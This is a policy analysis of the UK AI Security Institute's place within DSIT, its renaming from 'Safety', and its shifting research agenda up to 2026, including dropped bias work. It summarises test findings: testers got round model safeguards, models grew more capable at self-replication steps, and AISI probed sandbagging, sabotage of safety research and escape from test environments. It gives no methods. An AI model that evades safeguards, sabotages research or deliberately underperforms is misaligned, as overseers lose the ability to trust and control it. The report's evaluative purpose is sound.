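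DSIT's ministers could not delay the release of a frontier model that an evaluation had shown to be dangerous, although this would be the most useful power in that situation. Shami Chakrabarti, a member of the human rights committee, asked Narayan which regulators could block an AI system because of risks in its design. He could cite only limits on automated decisions in data protection law, and said that regulators in most other areas acted after release. In July he told the business committee that "we cannot stop those models". DSIT's secretary of state could warn other departments, press the company for changes or refuse to buy the product. Having testing and adoption in the same department made only the refusal to buy easier, and that option also conflicted most with the growth plan.

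### The case against

Some critics of the Action Plan thought that the government had put growth ahead of safety. Pia Hüsch of the Royal United Services Institute, a defence and security think tank, made this argument in The Digital Insider's *UK Government signs off sweeping AI action plan*. The law firm Hogan Lovells noticed a change of tone "from discussion of 'safety and risk' to 'opportunity and growth'" in *Unpacking the UK's AI Opportunities Action Plan*. David Alton, who chairs the human rights committee, put a similar criticism to Narayan, that the plan favoured innovation over effective regulation.

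These critics objected to the government's priorities, which would have been the same if AISI had belonged to another ministry. The narrower objection to a shared department is that even honest and competent staff may produce gentler findings if they work for a minister with a growth target. There is a precedent in the US Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety until Congress voted in 1974 to split the two jobs. The comparison is imperfect because the commission licensed reactors, whereas AISI's staff never have to approve a product. That removes one source of pressure, but they still have to decide what to write about each model.

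There is good evidence that working in DSIT did not stop AISI from publishing bad news. In December 2025, the month DSIT announced its partnership with Google DeepMind, AISI published a report in which testers had overcome the safeguards of every system they examined. Chi Onwurah cited the report in the human rights committee's hearing. AISI and DSIT also worked with outside experts on *AI Scenarios 2030*, which warned that AI could cause "potentially even existential harms, without government intervention". Charlie Maynard, a Liberal Democrat MP, read out the warning to the Business and Trade Committee.

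General warnings, however, are easier to publish than criticism of one company, because they don't single out an investor. The GPT-5.5 evaluation is the best evidence against the claim that AISI avoided offending DSIT's partners. OpenAI had signed its memorandum nine months before it launched the model, and DSIT wanted the company's investment, but AISI still reported the weakness it had found in the model's safeguards. This evidence is limited because OpenAI launched the model anyway, so the finding did little harm to the company or the minister.

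The account given by the minister, Narayan, was more reassuring than the test record. In the July hearing, Maynard raised the unfinished check on GPT-5.5's safeguards and said that AISI's results for two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, were interim and came from a compressed period of testing. Narayan disputed that AISI had been unable to evaluate the models, offered to send the committee more detail, and said that Britain got its first look "well before deployment". Both men had a point, since AISI had tested the models but had not finished everything it set out to do. Narayan did not change any finding, but he presented the results in the way most favourable to the government's approach. A minister with no stake in AI's success would have had less reason to do so.

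Self-censorship is harder to detect. Staff who know what their minister wants may choose a milder word, put off an awkward test or study a different risk without being told to. Narayan made his preferences clear in February 2026, when he welcomed a shift in international discussion from "super long-term risk" to harms that people were already experiencing. He described the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, where Sunak had launched AISI, as "a very insular, elite conversation". An ambitious official could have taken these remarks as a reason to avoid work on long-term risks. But AISI continued to study whether people might lose control of AI systems, and in July Narayan himself called that research central to its work.

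### Whether anyone has suppressed a finding

DSIT's agreements, ministers' public statements and their evidence to Parliament contain no record of anyone suppressing or altering an AISI finding. Onwurah and Maynard both questioned Narayan closely about the institute in 2026, and neither alleged that this had happened.

No case of crude interference is known, which is some evidence that none has happened, because a minister who ordered a change to a published number would have to rely on the developer, colleagues elsewhere in government and AISI's former staff to keep quiet.

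It is much weaker evidence against subtle interference. A company has good reason to complain if AISI exaggerates a danger, but little reason to if AISI plays one down. The public might object to a softened report, but they cannot compare it with the draft. AISI publishes only some of its results, so a missing report is not suspicious in itself. If staff censor themselves, there may be no earlier draft to find.

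An outside reviewer with security clearance could compare AISI's drafts with the published versions and check whether delays tended to follow unwelcome results. The reviewer could look especially at tests completed shortly before DSIT signed an agreement with the company being tested. If the reviewer found no pattern, ministers would have much better evidence for their claim that promotion and testing can share a department.

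## The change of name from Safety to Security

A minister can influence an institute's findings without editing its reports, by deciding which risks it looks for. Peter Kyle made such a decision on 14 February 2025, when he announced at the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. It would do more on crime and national security and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, though Kyle also said that its work would not change.

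### What Kyle announced

Earlier that week, Britain and the United States had declined to sign the main declaration of the AI Action Summit in Paris, a successor to Sunak's summit at Bletchley Park. Sixty countries, including France, China and India, signed it and pledged an "open", "inclusive" and "ethical" approach to AI, according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. British officials agreed with much of the text but wanted more "practical clarity" on global governance and more attention to national security. Twycross (2025), a culture minister, gave the same reasons in a letter to a member of the House of Lords that July. JD Vance, the American vice-president, had told the summit that nobody would win the AI future by "hand-wringing about safety" (Axios, 2025).

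*Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference* bases the case for the new name on threats to the country. Kyle described criminals who had used a live deepfake on a video call to steal $25 million. He said that AI models first performed at PhD level on sets of chemistry and biology questions in 2024, and that every model the institute had tested was vulnerable to attempts to get round its safeguards.

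He gave the institute a new criminal misuse team, which would work with the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing. In its press release, the UK government singled out AI-generated images of child sexual abuse and said the team would look for ways to stop abusers from making them. The institute would also work with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory to assess whether people could use a model's scientific abilities for harmful as well as peaceful purposes. Its other partners would include the National Cyber Security Centre and the Laboratory for AI Security Research.

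Kyle also told the institute to take a leading role in testing models from any country, whether closed or open for anyone to download. Near the start of the speech, he had mentioned DeepSeek, a Chinese developer whose success had just surprised the industry. The results of this testing would go to Britain's allies but not to the public.

Ten days later, Kyle (2025) explained the decision to Parliament in a letter to Onwurah. He wrote that the change brought the institute "into line with public expectations", though he cited no survey. He said other parts of DSIT would deal with bias and freedom of speech. He named the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which helped develop ways to reduce bias, and the department's work on AI assurance, which was meant to help organisations adopt AI safely.

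### Whether the focus had always been security

Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, said in the press release that its focus "from the start has been on security". In a written statement to the Commons on 24 February, Kyle (2025) likewise described the institute's priorities as ones the team had "always focused on". The UK government had listed four areas for early evaluations in the institute's founding paper of November 2023, and Kyle clearly kept three of them.

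| Area of evaluation in 2023 | Kyle's position in February 2025 |
|---|---|
| Misuse, such as help with cybercrime or with chemical and biological weapons | A central concern, with a new team for criminal misuse |
| Societal impacts, such as bias, discrimination, privacy harms and psychological effects | No focus on bias; no mention of privacy or psychological effects |
| The strength of safeguards and the security of AI systems | Still part of the work |
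| Loss of human control over AI | Still part of the work; he said such a loss "would be catastrophic" |

The institute's links with defence also predated the change of name. The founding paper included plans for the institute to draw on experts from "the defence and national security community". In early 2024, the institute chose chemical and biological abilities and cyberattacks as its two areas of work on misuse, because they could cause large-scale harm. Hogarth could fairly say that security had been part of the institute's work from the start.

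He could not fairly call it the whole focus. When Sunak opened the institute, the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* said it would explore "all the risks", from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to humanity losing control of AI completely.

In February 2024, the AI Safety Institute described its own research on bias, including an experiment in which researchers invented profiles of teenagers and asked a language model to recommend careers. They varied the teenagers' sex and their parents' jobs, which stood in for social class. For a teenager who liked French and history and had affluent parents, the model suggested becoming a diplomat 93% of the time and a historian 4% of the time. For the same teenager with less affluent parents, it suggested diplomat 13% of the time and historian 74%. The researchers also repeated an earlier study of stereotypes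 in AI-generated images and found that newer models still produced them.

The institute had appointed Chris Summerfield, a neuroscientist at Oxford, to lead its work on societal impacts with a team of engineers and social scientists, and it planned to expand these evaluations.

Kyle and his department described the excluded work in three ways. In Munich, Kyle said the staff "are not looking into freedom of speech" and "are not deciding what counts as bias", which suggested that they had never done so. In the press release, his department wrote that the institute "will not focus" on these subjects, which suggested a change. Kyle told the Commons that the work "does not centre on" them. The last version is the most accurate, because the institute had researched bias, but never as its main subject.

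### A clearer label

Brooksl reported that Kyle told the broadcaster ITN he was changing the name "to be honest with the public about the work we're actually doing". Kyle had spent about seven months as secretary of state watching the institute test models for chemical, biological and radiological dangers. The word "safety" might have led people to expect the institute to moderate social media or check consumer products, so there was a reasonable case for a name that pointed to weapons and cyberattacks.

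But "security" is also a misleading name by the government's own definitions. In the founding paper, ministers defined AI safety as preventing all harms from AI, deliberate or accidental, and AI security as protecting AI systems themselves from attack, theft and disruption. A model can be secure in that sense and still explain how to make a weapon. Kyle used the word more broadly, to mean national security and protection from crime, which covers most of what the institute does. Even that meaning doesn't fit loss of control well, because an AI system could escape its operators' control without any criminal or foreign state being involved.

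This ambiguity misled some of the first people to write about the change. Meyer (2025) wrote in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, a Fortune article, that the institute no longer appeared to focus on the danger of "AI running amok". But Kyle told the audience in Munich that the staff wanted to understand how AI could "undermine human control". MLex's *UK changes AI ‘Safety’ to ‘Security’ Institute with new cybercrime, CSAM remit* (2025) summarised the announcement and described a broader role that now included fraud and child sexual abuse as well as existential risks.

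Some American supporters of AI safety cared more about the work than the name. MacKenzie's *UK Renames AI Institute Following Paris Summit* quotes Brad Carson, president of the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, as saying that "the title above the door may change, but the work needs to go on". The Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* argued that a similar change in America would be fine, but that looking only at misuse would be like worrying about an aeroplane's pilot and ignoring the safety of the aeroplane. Kyle's change avoided this problem, at least on paper, because he kept the work on models that might be dangerous without a malicious user.

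Ministers also kept using the word "safety". In July 2025, Patrick Vallance, the science minister, told the House of Lords that the importance of safety in AI "is why we formed the AI Security Institute". Narayan was still writing about "the scientific field of AI safety" in March 2026.

### A message to Washington and to investors

Many observers thought the new name was aimed at the Trump administration. Meyer saw it as part of a strategy of "falling into lockstep" with the president. Bloomberg Law's *UK Revamps AI Strategy Following Vance’s Push for Tech Dominance* (2025) described Britain as reshaping its policy to align better with America's, and a commentary from London Business School concluded that the government had "clearly listened to Vance". The Trump administration dropped "safety" from its own institute's name in June 2025, when the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from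 U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) announced the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

Much of the evidence for this reading is about timing. Kyle spoke in the same week as Vance, after Britain had joined the United States in refusing to sign the Paris declaration. Tech Brew's *Governments are backing off AI safety concerns* (2025) cited a Politico report that several changes to the institute's website matched themes in Vance's speech.

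Kyle's government also had a wider interest in pleasing Washington. *Fears Grow Over Delay of UK AI Safety Bill* (Jackson, 2025) reports that anonymous Labour sources had told the Guardian that ministers were holding back their AI bill partly for this reason. The bill was meant to hold companies to their voluntary promises to let governments test their models. Onwurah's committee asked Vallance whether the bill's absence was a response to Vance and Elon Musk's criticism of European regulation.

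None of this proves that Vance prompted the new name. Kyle did not say when he chose it, and governments often prepare such announcements for weeks. That week a Downing Street spokesperson said "this isn't about the US", but was talking about the Paris declaration.

Kyle's references to freedom of speech are better evidence that he had an American audience in mind. The 2023 list of evaluation areas included bias but not freedom of speech. The nearest items were disinformation and manipulation, so Kyle was largely ruling out work the institute had never planned to do. His denial makes more sense as reassurance for people who suspected government AI experts of policing opinions. Vance had complained in Paris about AI becoming a tool for "authoritarian censorship".

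The message for investors was more open. In a statement before the speech, Kyle called AI "a technology we need to supercharge, not suppress". In Munich he promised that the institute's testing was "not a barrier to market access". This had been true since 2023, but the assurance was useful to foreign companies. His department announced its memorandum with Anthropic the same day. Computing's *UK’s AI Safety Institute drops ‘safety’* concluded that the government would not let safety concerns stand in the way of progress.

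Some advocates of faster adoption wanted Kyle to go much further. Bhatti, of the think tank Center for Data Innovation, argued in *UK AISI Rebrand Highlights a Missed Chance to Champion Global AI Solutions* for an "AI Solutions Institute" that would spread good ways of using the technology. Bhatti thought this would do more for progress than "doubling down" on a narrow set of risks. Kyle's institute still spent its time looking for dangers, and in the same speech he warned about losing control of AI, which was far from what Vance had asked for. The influence of Washington and investors is easier to see in how Kyle presented the institute than in most of what he told it to do.

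### What the institute lost

Bias is the clearest exception. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of AI on society, was "deeply concerned" that Kyle had cut bias from the AI Security Institute's scope, according to LBC's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. He cited scandals over biased systems in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain, and warned that ignoring such risks could turn the public against AI. Ministers also believed that adoption depended on public trust, but Birtwistle saw this as a reason for the institute to study bias. Andrew Dudfield of Full Fact, a fact-checking organisation, called the change a "disappointing downgrade of ethical considerations".

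Meyer asked the government who would now monitor bias and had received no answer before Fortune published the article. Kyle partly answered the question in his letter to Onwurah, but neither of the programmes he named was set up to test frontier models before release, and he did not say that either would take over this testing. The institute had the staff and the agreements with developers to do it. When Kyle removed bias from the institute's focus, he probably left nobody in government to check the most powerful models for bias before their release.

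There was a respectable argument for this choice. The institute was small, and its role under the founding paper was to concentrate on research that universities and companies could not or would not do. Outside researchers can study biased career advice with an ordinary user account, but they cannot run tests that depend on secret knowledge of weapons.

Kyle gave a different reason, saying that the staff "are not politicians – nor should they be", which implied that judging bias was a political task. The career experiment weakens this argument, because the researchers could measure how much a model's advice changed with the parents' jobs without deciding what the government should do about it. Tests for weapons also leave ministers with a political judgement about how much danger to accept.

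In *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety*, Rachovitsa (2025), a human rights lawyer at the University of Nottingham, saw a much larger retreat. She found that the institute had removed references to "unequal outcomes" and "harming individual welfare" from its public materials and replaced "societal impacts" with "societal resilience". She also reported that Britain and the United States had unsuccessfully proposed a new name for the international network of AI safety institutes. The director of South Korea's institute responded to the tension, saying that "safety risks don't suddenly disappear".

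The changes of wording support Rachovitsa's view that the government wanted less attention on social harms. Studying "impacts" can include looking at who suffers from a technology, while "resilience" suggests helping society to cope with it. But she went too far in writing that the institute now focused only on security risks, which she defined as threats to AI systems from outside attackers. The institute's work on weapons and loss of control does not fit that definition. In October 2025 the UK government told the House of Lords that the institute studied cyber, chemical and biological risks, criminal misuse and "risks from autonomous systems". The answer did not mention bias or other social harms. The institute's later list of research areas included human influence and societal resilience.

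The evidence therefore supports a limited narrowing of the institute's scope. Kyle removed one subject the institute had studied and gave less prominence to the social harms around it, but he kept the work on catastrophic risks and expanded the work on crime.

### The objection to closer defence ties

The AI Now Institute, an American research organisation, was more worried about Kyle's additions. Its chief AI scientist, Khlaaf (2025), argued that the partnership with the defence laboratory showed the government turning towards the use of frontier AI by the armed forces and security services. Major AI companies had recently announced plans to supply their models for such work. Khlaaf warned that attackers could exploit weaknesses in these models, and that an adversary might extract sensitive information from a model trained on it.

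She welcomed signs that the institute might investigate these dangers, but feared it would apply "piecemeal or superficial scrutiny" in the name of security and so clear the models for use too early. She wanted independent evaluations, "insulated from industry partnerships".

Kyle's letter to Onwurah ten days later addressed part of this criticism without mentioning it. He wrote that the two teams would assess models' "dual-use scientific capabilities", which means finding out what a model could help someone do. This differs from certifying a model as safe for a military user, and the institute had said since 2023 that it would not declare any system safe.

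Khlaaf's point about independence is harder to answer. Kyle called the institute's work "rooted in the strength of our partnerships" with AI companies. If the armed forces also wanted to buy one of those companies' models, both they and the institute's own department would have an interest in the model doing well in the institute's tests. The security label could make the problem worse, since defence work gives officials another legitimate reason to keep findings secret.

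### A new remit without a vote

The House of Commons was in recess when Kyle spoke. MPs had last met on 13 February and returned on 24 February (Hansard, 2025). Kyle sent his written statement the day they returned, and the UK government repeated it in the House of Lords. Ministers do not take questions in the chamber on written statements. His letter appeared on the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's website on 12 March (*Correspondence from Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology*, 2025). MPs could question the decision by then, but Kyle had already carried it out.

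Peter Kyle could change the institute's remit himself without evading any rule, because the institute was a directorate of his department and its founding paper did not have the force of law. In Munich he presented the changes as his own decisions, saying "I am renaming our AI Safety Institute" and "I've instructed the Security Institute" to test models from everywhere.

If an Act had required the institute to study societal impacts, Kyle would have needed Parliament's agreement to remove that duty. He would also have had to explain in a debate why bias no longer belonged in the institute's remit. Ministers had said a month earlier that they intended to make the institute a statutory body, but Kyle changed its remit before Parliament could set one in law.

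Hogarth may well have agreed with Kyle, and his account of the institute's history was partly right, but he gave it in the minister's press release. A chair who thought the new remit left out something important could have argued in private or resigned, but could not have rejected it.

This arrangement also has the advantage of speed. Kyle could set up a team to work on child sexual abuse images without waiting for a bill, and could respond to DeepSeek within weeks. A later minister could likewise restore the work on bias, or end the work on loss of control, by giving another speech.

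## What happened to the institute's research agenda

Kyle's speech in Munich changed what AISI was supposed to study, but the institute's publications are better evidence of what its staff studied. Between early 2024 and June 2026, they wrote more and more about cyberattacks and about AI systems that might escape human control. Bias disappeared from their published work about a year before Kyle ruled it out as a research topic.

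### The stated agenda at three dates

In the founding paper of November 2023, the UK government expected the four areas for early evaluations to expand as the institute grew. It also suggested research well beyond tests for weapons. Staff might look for ways to check training data for bias, or to stop personalised assistants from creating filter bubbles. They might also try to measure AI's "diffuse and hard-to-measure effects" on society.

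The AI Security Institute published its next full statement, *Our Research Agenda*, on 6 May 2025, three months after changing its name. The agenda covers six kinds of risk: cyber misuse, dual-use science (research, mainly in chemistry and biology, that can serve peaceful or harmful ends), criminal misuse, autonomous systems, societal resilience and human influence. It also covers three kinds of solution: safeguards against misuse, control and alignment. Control means monitoring and restricting a model so that it can't do serious harm even if it tries. Alignment aims for a model that doesn't try to do such harm.

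AISI said it had chosen these subjects by favouring risks that could cause severe and widespread harm or threaten national security, risks that the most advanced models make worse, and solutions that a government body is well placed to deliver. It also wrote that it had changed the programme over time in response to AI's growing abilities "as well as government and international priorities". Politics therefore had some part in the agenda by AISI's account, though AISI did not say which subjects it had affected.

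The best guide to the AI Security Institute's research agenda in June 2026, just before the government abolished DSIT, is the list of team names it attached to its publications and what those teams had recently published.

| Subject | November 2023 | May 2025 | June 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Part of "dual-use capabilities" | A separate risk area | A team shared with autonomous systems | Kept and expanded |
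| Chemistry and biology | Part of "dual-use capabilities" | "Dual-use science", with details withheld | Test results published in December 2025, but no team on the list | Kept and renamed |
| Other crime | Not a separate subject | "Criminal misuse", with child sexual abuse images as an emerging area | Work on fraud, published by the societal resilience team | Added |
| Loss of control | One of the four areas | "Autonomous systems", plus research on control | Teams for control and model transparency | Kept, renamed and expanded |
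| Alignment | Only a general interest in safer systems | A separate programme | A team and a large grant fund | Added |
| Safeguards | "System safety and security" | "Safeguard analysis" | Work of the Red Team | Kept and renamed |
| Persuasion and psychological effects | Part of "societal impacts" | "Human influence" | A human influence team | Kept and renamed |
| AI's effects on the economy and vital services | Only in general terms | "Societal resilience" | A societal resilience team | Added |
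| Bias and discrimination | Part of "societal impacts" | Absent | Absent | Dropped |
| Privacy | Part of "societal impacts" | Not a separate subject | Not a separate subject | Dropped |

AISI thus split up the work it had grouped under societal impacts. Persuasion gained its own team, but nobody took over the work on bias. AISI described societal resilience as a new activity for 2025, covering dangers such as unstable markets and people's overreliance on AI.

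One item in the 2025 agenda resembles AISI's earlier work: a plan to study whether people who ask chatbots for advice on health, relationships or careers end up better or worse off. AISI's 2024 experiment on career advice measured whether a model gave different advice to teenagers from richer and poorer families. A study of average wellbeing could miss that difference.

### What the institute published

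The AI Security Institute (AISI) listed 85 posts on its blog between February 2024 and June 2026. This count uses two AISI sources: *AISI Blog*, a feed of the posts that runs to 20 April 2026, and *Updates on AISI's work* for the rest. Of the 85 posts, 24 were about partnerships, grants, staff, events or plans. The table below sorts the other 61 by the main subject of their title and summary, counting each post once.

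Some of these classifications are debatable. Attacks on training data count as safeguards work because AISI classifies them that way in its agenda. Loss of control includes tests of whether models sabotage research, hide their abilities or break out of a test environment. Loss of control shares a row with alignment because many posts deal with both.

| Main subject | 2024 | 2025 | January to June 2026 |
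|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks and other crime | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| Chemistry and biology | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Loss of control and alignment | 2 | 7 | 5 |
| Safeguards | 0 | 6 | 1 |
| Effects on people and society | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Bias | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Testing methods, or several subjects | 9 | 9 | 2 |
| Total | 14 | 28 | 19 |

Posts about cyberattacks and crime grew from about a tenth of AISI's research posts in 2025 to more than a third in the first half of 2026. The share about loss of control and alignment stayed at about a quarter. The share about effects on people and society rose from a tenth to a fifth, which doesn't suggest that AISI was abandoning the subject. But there were so few posts that reclassifying two or three would change these shares noticeably, and the count gives a short notice the same weight as a large study.

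The count also covers only what AISI chose to publish. Chemistry and biology barely appear in it, probably for security reasons, although AISI tested models heavily in both. AISI had no security reason to withhold research on bias, so the zeros in the bias row are better evidence that this work had stopped or become very small.

Bias appears once in the period, in the February 2024 account of AISI's approach, which the table counts under several subjects. In May 2024, when Rishi Sunak was still prime minister and Donald Trump had not yet won his second term, the institute published its first set of technical results. They covered cyber, chemical and biological abilities, agents and safeguards. No later post presented a study of bias.

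The topics of one team's posts also changed. The AI Security Institute lists six Red Team posts from February to October 2025, all about safeguards, attacks on models or the risks of models that anyone can download. Three of the next four were about misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its users or developers did not intend. One of these three, published in April 2026, described tests of whether a model would sabotage AI safety research.

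### What the tests found

The AI Security Institute's broadest set of results is in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025. For most measurements, staff had each model attempt every task ten times, then tracked the best result achieved so far. They did not name the models.

The results in biology and chemistry were among the most worrying. AISI wrote more than 280 open-ended questions for each subject and gave them to people with doctorates or similar experience, who scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. Models first beat the experts in biology in 2024, and by 2025 their scores were up to 60% higher. In another study, novices tried to write a laboratory procedure for recovering a virus. Their odds of producing a workable one were 4.7 times as high with a frontier model as with the internet alone (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9).

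Safeguards had improved, but unevenly. AISI's specialists took ten minutes to find a general way round one model's defences against biological misuse, and more than seven hours to do the same for a model released six months later. Defences against other kinds of harmful request were often much easier to get round, and more capable models were not reliably better protected.

To study loss of control, AISI measured skills a model would need to copy itself across the internet, such as buying computing power and passing a bank's identity checks. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 such tests. By the summer of 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. AISI still thought a model was unlikely to copy itself in real conditions, because models struggled with the later steps. Staff also searched more than 2,700 records of past tests for signs that a model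 had deliberately done badly, and found none.

The chapter on society covers political persuasion, emotional dependence and the use of AI agents in finance. In a survey of 2,028 people in Britain, a third had used AI for emotional support or social contact in the past year, and 4% did so daily. In another study, 13% of eligible voters had used chatbots to research election topics in the week before the 2024 general election. In an experiment, people learned as much about politics from chatbots as from an ordinary internet search. But AISI also found that methods for making a model more persuasive tend to make it less accurate.

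AISI explained that it looked for social effects closely tied to progress in AI's abilities rather than "more diffuse economic or environmental effects". The 2023 founding paper had suggested measuring diffuse effects as a possible research project. The new rule would also tend to exclude bias, which can persist from one model to the next without getting worse.

*How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* sets out the method behind the AI Security Institute's May 2026 warning about cyberattacks. The institute's staff estimated how long each of their cyber tasks would take a human expert, and timed real experts on more than a third of them. They then worked out the length of task that each model could complete 80% of the time. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was 16 minutes.

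AISI estimated in November 2025 that this length was doubling every eight months, which would nearly triple it in a year. In February 2026 it estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months, which would increase the length nearly sixfold in a year. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat even the faster trend.

AISI acknowledged weaknesses in this estimate. Only six tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and the newest models completed nearly all of them, so the tests could no longer measure the models' limits. AISI had also capped how much text a model could process on each task, which understated what the models could do. The basic finding still looks sound. When any one model was left out, the February estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Separate results on software tasks from METR, a research non-profit, implied a doubling time of 4.2 months.

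### Where the grants went

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, the government announced AISI's first grant programme, which would fund research on "systemic AI safety", or AI's effects on society's institutions and infrastructure. Computer Weekly reported that the programme was meant to broaden the institute's remit. The UK government's *Systemic AI Safety Fast Grants* explained that AISI had so far concentrated on models themselves, but that the risks also depended on the systems around them. The first phase was worth £4 million. In April 2025, two months after Kyle's speech, the institute's *Strengthening AI resilience* announced 20 awards of up to £200,000 each.

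The AI Security Institute's Challenge Fund offered £50,000 to £200,000 per project. The institute's *Grants* page describes the fund's purpose as tackling "four critical AI security challenges", and its suggested fields include cyberattacks and misuse. The fund was also open to other topics in safe and secure AI, so its security label did not limit it to crime and defence.

AISI launched the much larger Alignment Project in July 2025 with more than £15 million, and by February 2026 partners had raised the total to £27 million, according to the AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The project received more than 800 applications from 42 countries, asked 101 applicants for full proposals and funded 60 projects, an average of about £450,000 each.

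The winners came from economics, mathematics and cognitive science as well as computing. LawZero, a non-profit founded by computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is designing a system in which one part proposes hypotheses and another checks them, in language people can read. A group led by economists at Yale and MIT is studying, among other things, whether making an AI system forget some of what it learns could help people control its behaviour.

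AISI led a fund for alignment research nearly seven times the size of the first phase of its grants for research on society. The comparison overstates AISI's own preference for alignment, because governments, charities and companies all contributed to the larger fund. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total, and Anthropic and Microsoft also backed it. These companies need alignment research for their own products, and AISI tests models from at least two of them. The money went to outside researchers rather than to AISI's evaluations, but the companies' support helped determine which subject could grow fastest.

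AISI's commitment to the fund was also less certain than the fund's size suggests. In February 2026 it promised to open another round that summer. AISI later said on its page *The Alignment Project* that a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, though it still expected to run other academic grants.

### Why the agenda changed

The department's growth aims, pressure to agree with the United States and rising risks from AI could each have changed AISI's work. A department focused on growth would favour research that encourages people to use AI and avoid research that embarrasses suppliers. A government trying to please the Trump administration would avoid research on bias and political speech, and might play down loss of control. If staff were responding only to the risks, their work should have grown where models were becoming more dangerous, whichever department the institute belonged to.

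#### Cyberattacks and crime

All three explanations are compatible with more work on cyberattacks. Secure AI is easier to sell, the institute's new name included "security", and models were becoming much better at hacking. The timing fits the last explanation best. AISI published only one post mainly about cyber tests in the ten months after Kyle's speech. The number surged in 2026, when its own measurements showed that progress had accelerated. METR's similar result makes it unlikely that AISI exaggerated the threat because it had been told to look for security threats.

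Models that anyone can download were also catching up. In July 2026, the AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that the best of them trailed the leading closed models by four to seven months on cyber tasks, down from six to ten months for much of 2025. Developers cannot withdraw such a model or repair its safeguards once people have copied it. This gave AISI a reason, independent of ministers' wishes, to test more models.

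The work on other crime has a more political origin, since Kyle had asked for it. AISI published posts on crime and on child sexual abuse images within the year. The subject can still be worth studying even though it was chosen politically, because AI makes some of these crimes easier to commit.

#### Loss of control and alignment

The expansion of this work counts against the American explanation. A few months after Vance's speech in Paris, AISI started a large fund to stop advanced AI from acting against people's wishes. The economic growth explanation fits only loosely. AISI argued that people need confidence in AI to enjoy its benefits, but most businesses don't wait for superintelligence to be aligned before deciding whether to buy a chatbot.

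Rising risk is a better explanation, given the results on self-replication. In March 2025, the AI Security Institute (AISI)'s *How we're addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations* argued that AI's abilities were advancing faster than the means of controlling them. But the work had begun by August 2024, when AISI was already planning to write safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe) with a focus on loss of control.

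The staff's interests probably shaped the agenda too, since an institute that recruits leading specialists tends to study what they know best. Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist, was the lead author of a 2018 paper on making AI systems safer by having them debate each other, and the alignment team's first plans built on that method. The staff's influence gave the agenda some protection from ministers, but it also meant that a subject without a senior advocate could easily be neglected.

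#### Effects on society

The department's growth aims are easier to see in the systemic safety grants. The UK government's *Research programme to ensure UK economy uses AI to grow safely* announced their opening in October 2024, before Trump's election and four months before AISI was renamed. Quinn's *UK Gov Scheme Launched to Boost AI Safety Research* quotes Kyle as saying at the time, "My focus is on speeding up the adoption of AI across the country". Sunak's government had also wanted some of the money to go to research on using AI to raise productivity.

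In February 2026 AISI published a pilot study, conducted with the government's new Future of Work Unit, of how much AI raises workers' productivity on common tasks. The founding paper contains no plan for such work, and the results would help a minister who wanted firms to adopt AI. They would also help a government prepare for job losses, so the study alone doesn't show that AISI's research agenda had come to serve the growth plan.

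Other AISI studies were awkward for the government's growth agenda and its relations with Washington. In September and December 2025, AISI published research on chatbots' political influence, after ministers had ruled out work on freedom of speech. It also reported that users of an AI companion service described anxiety and lost sleep during an outage. A department that wanted only good publicity for AI would have been unlikely to choose these subjects.

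Ministers had more influence over the presentation of the institute's work. In the UK government's press release for the Trends Report, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025), officials called AI central to "national renewal" and linked the institute's testing to cleaner energy and more efficient public services. The report itself contained the findings about viruses, hacking and weak safeguards.

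#### Bias

Growing risks from AI cannot explain why AISI dropped its research on bias, because the institute published no evidence that bias had become a smaller problem. Two political explanations are plausible. Bias research could embarrass companies whose products the government wanted to use, and the Trump administration was hostile to the subject.

But neither explanation fits the timing, because the work faded from view in 2024. The simplest explanation is that AISI's small team had limited time and was choosing to work on risks that might kill many people or threaten national security. Kyle's decision in February 2025 turned a neglected subject into one the staff were not supposed to study, and he probably made it partly with Washington in mind.

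#### Evidence that would settle the question

AISI's internal work plans from autumn 2024 would be the most useful evidence. If they included money and staff for bias research in 2025, and someone removed them around the time of Kyle's speech, the decision was political. If the institute had already dropped the subject, Kyle was mainly announcing its decision. Drafts of the May 2025 agenda, with the department's comments, would show whether officials asked for other changes.

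Figures for each team's staff and spending would help test the growth explanation. If risk drove the agenda, money should have followed the test results, including those that made adoption less attractive. If the growth plan drove it, teams whose work supported adoption should have gained staff and money even when tests found the dangers elsewhere. Messages between British and American officials about AISI's scope would be the best test of the third explanation. Without such records, the published work supports rising risk as the main reason for what AISI added and political convenience as a likely reason why bias did not return to the agenda.

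### Questions without a public tester

Kyle's decision left no public body to test frontier models for bias before their release, and no one in government regularly checked whether a new version was more biased than the last. Developers could run these tests themselves, but the government had founded AISI partly because outsiders could not verify what companies reported about their own models.

After ten hearings and more than 70 written submissions, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights found in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (September 2026) that discrimination by AI was a serious and present problem. The committee described systems that profile prisoners in ways that disproportionately affect Black and minority ethnic people. It also heard of systems that flag workers for disciplinary action without good reason. It warned that because one system can make many decisions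 quickly, the harm can spread before anyone notices.

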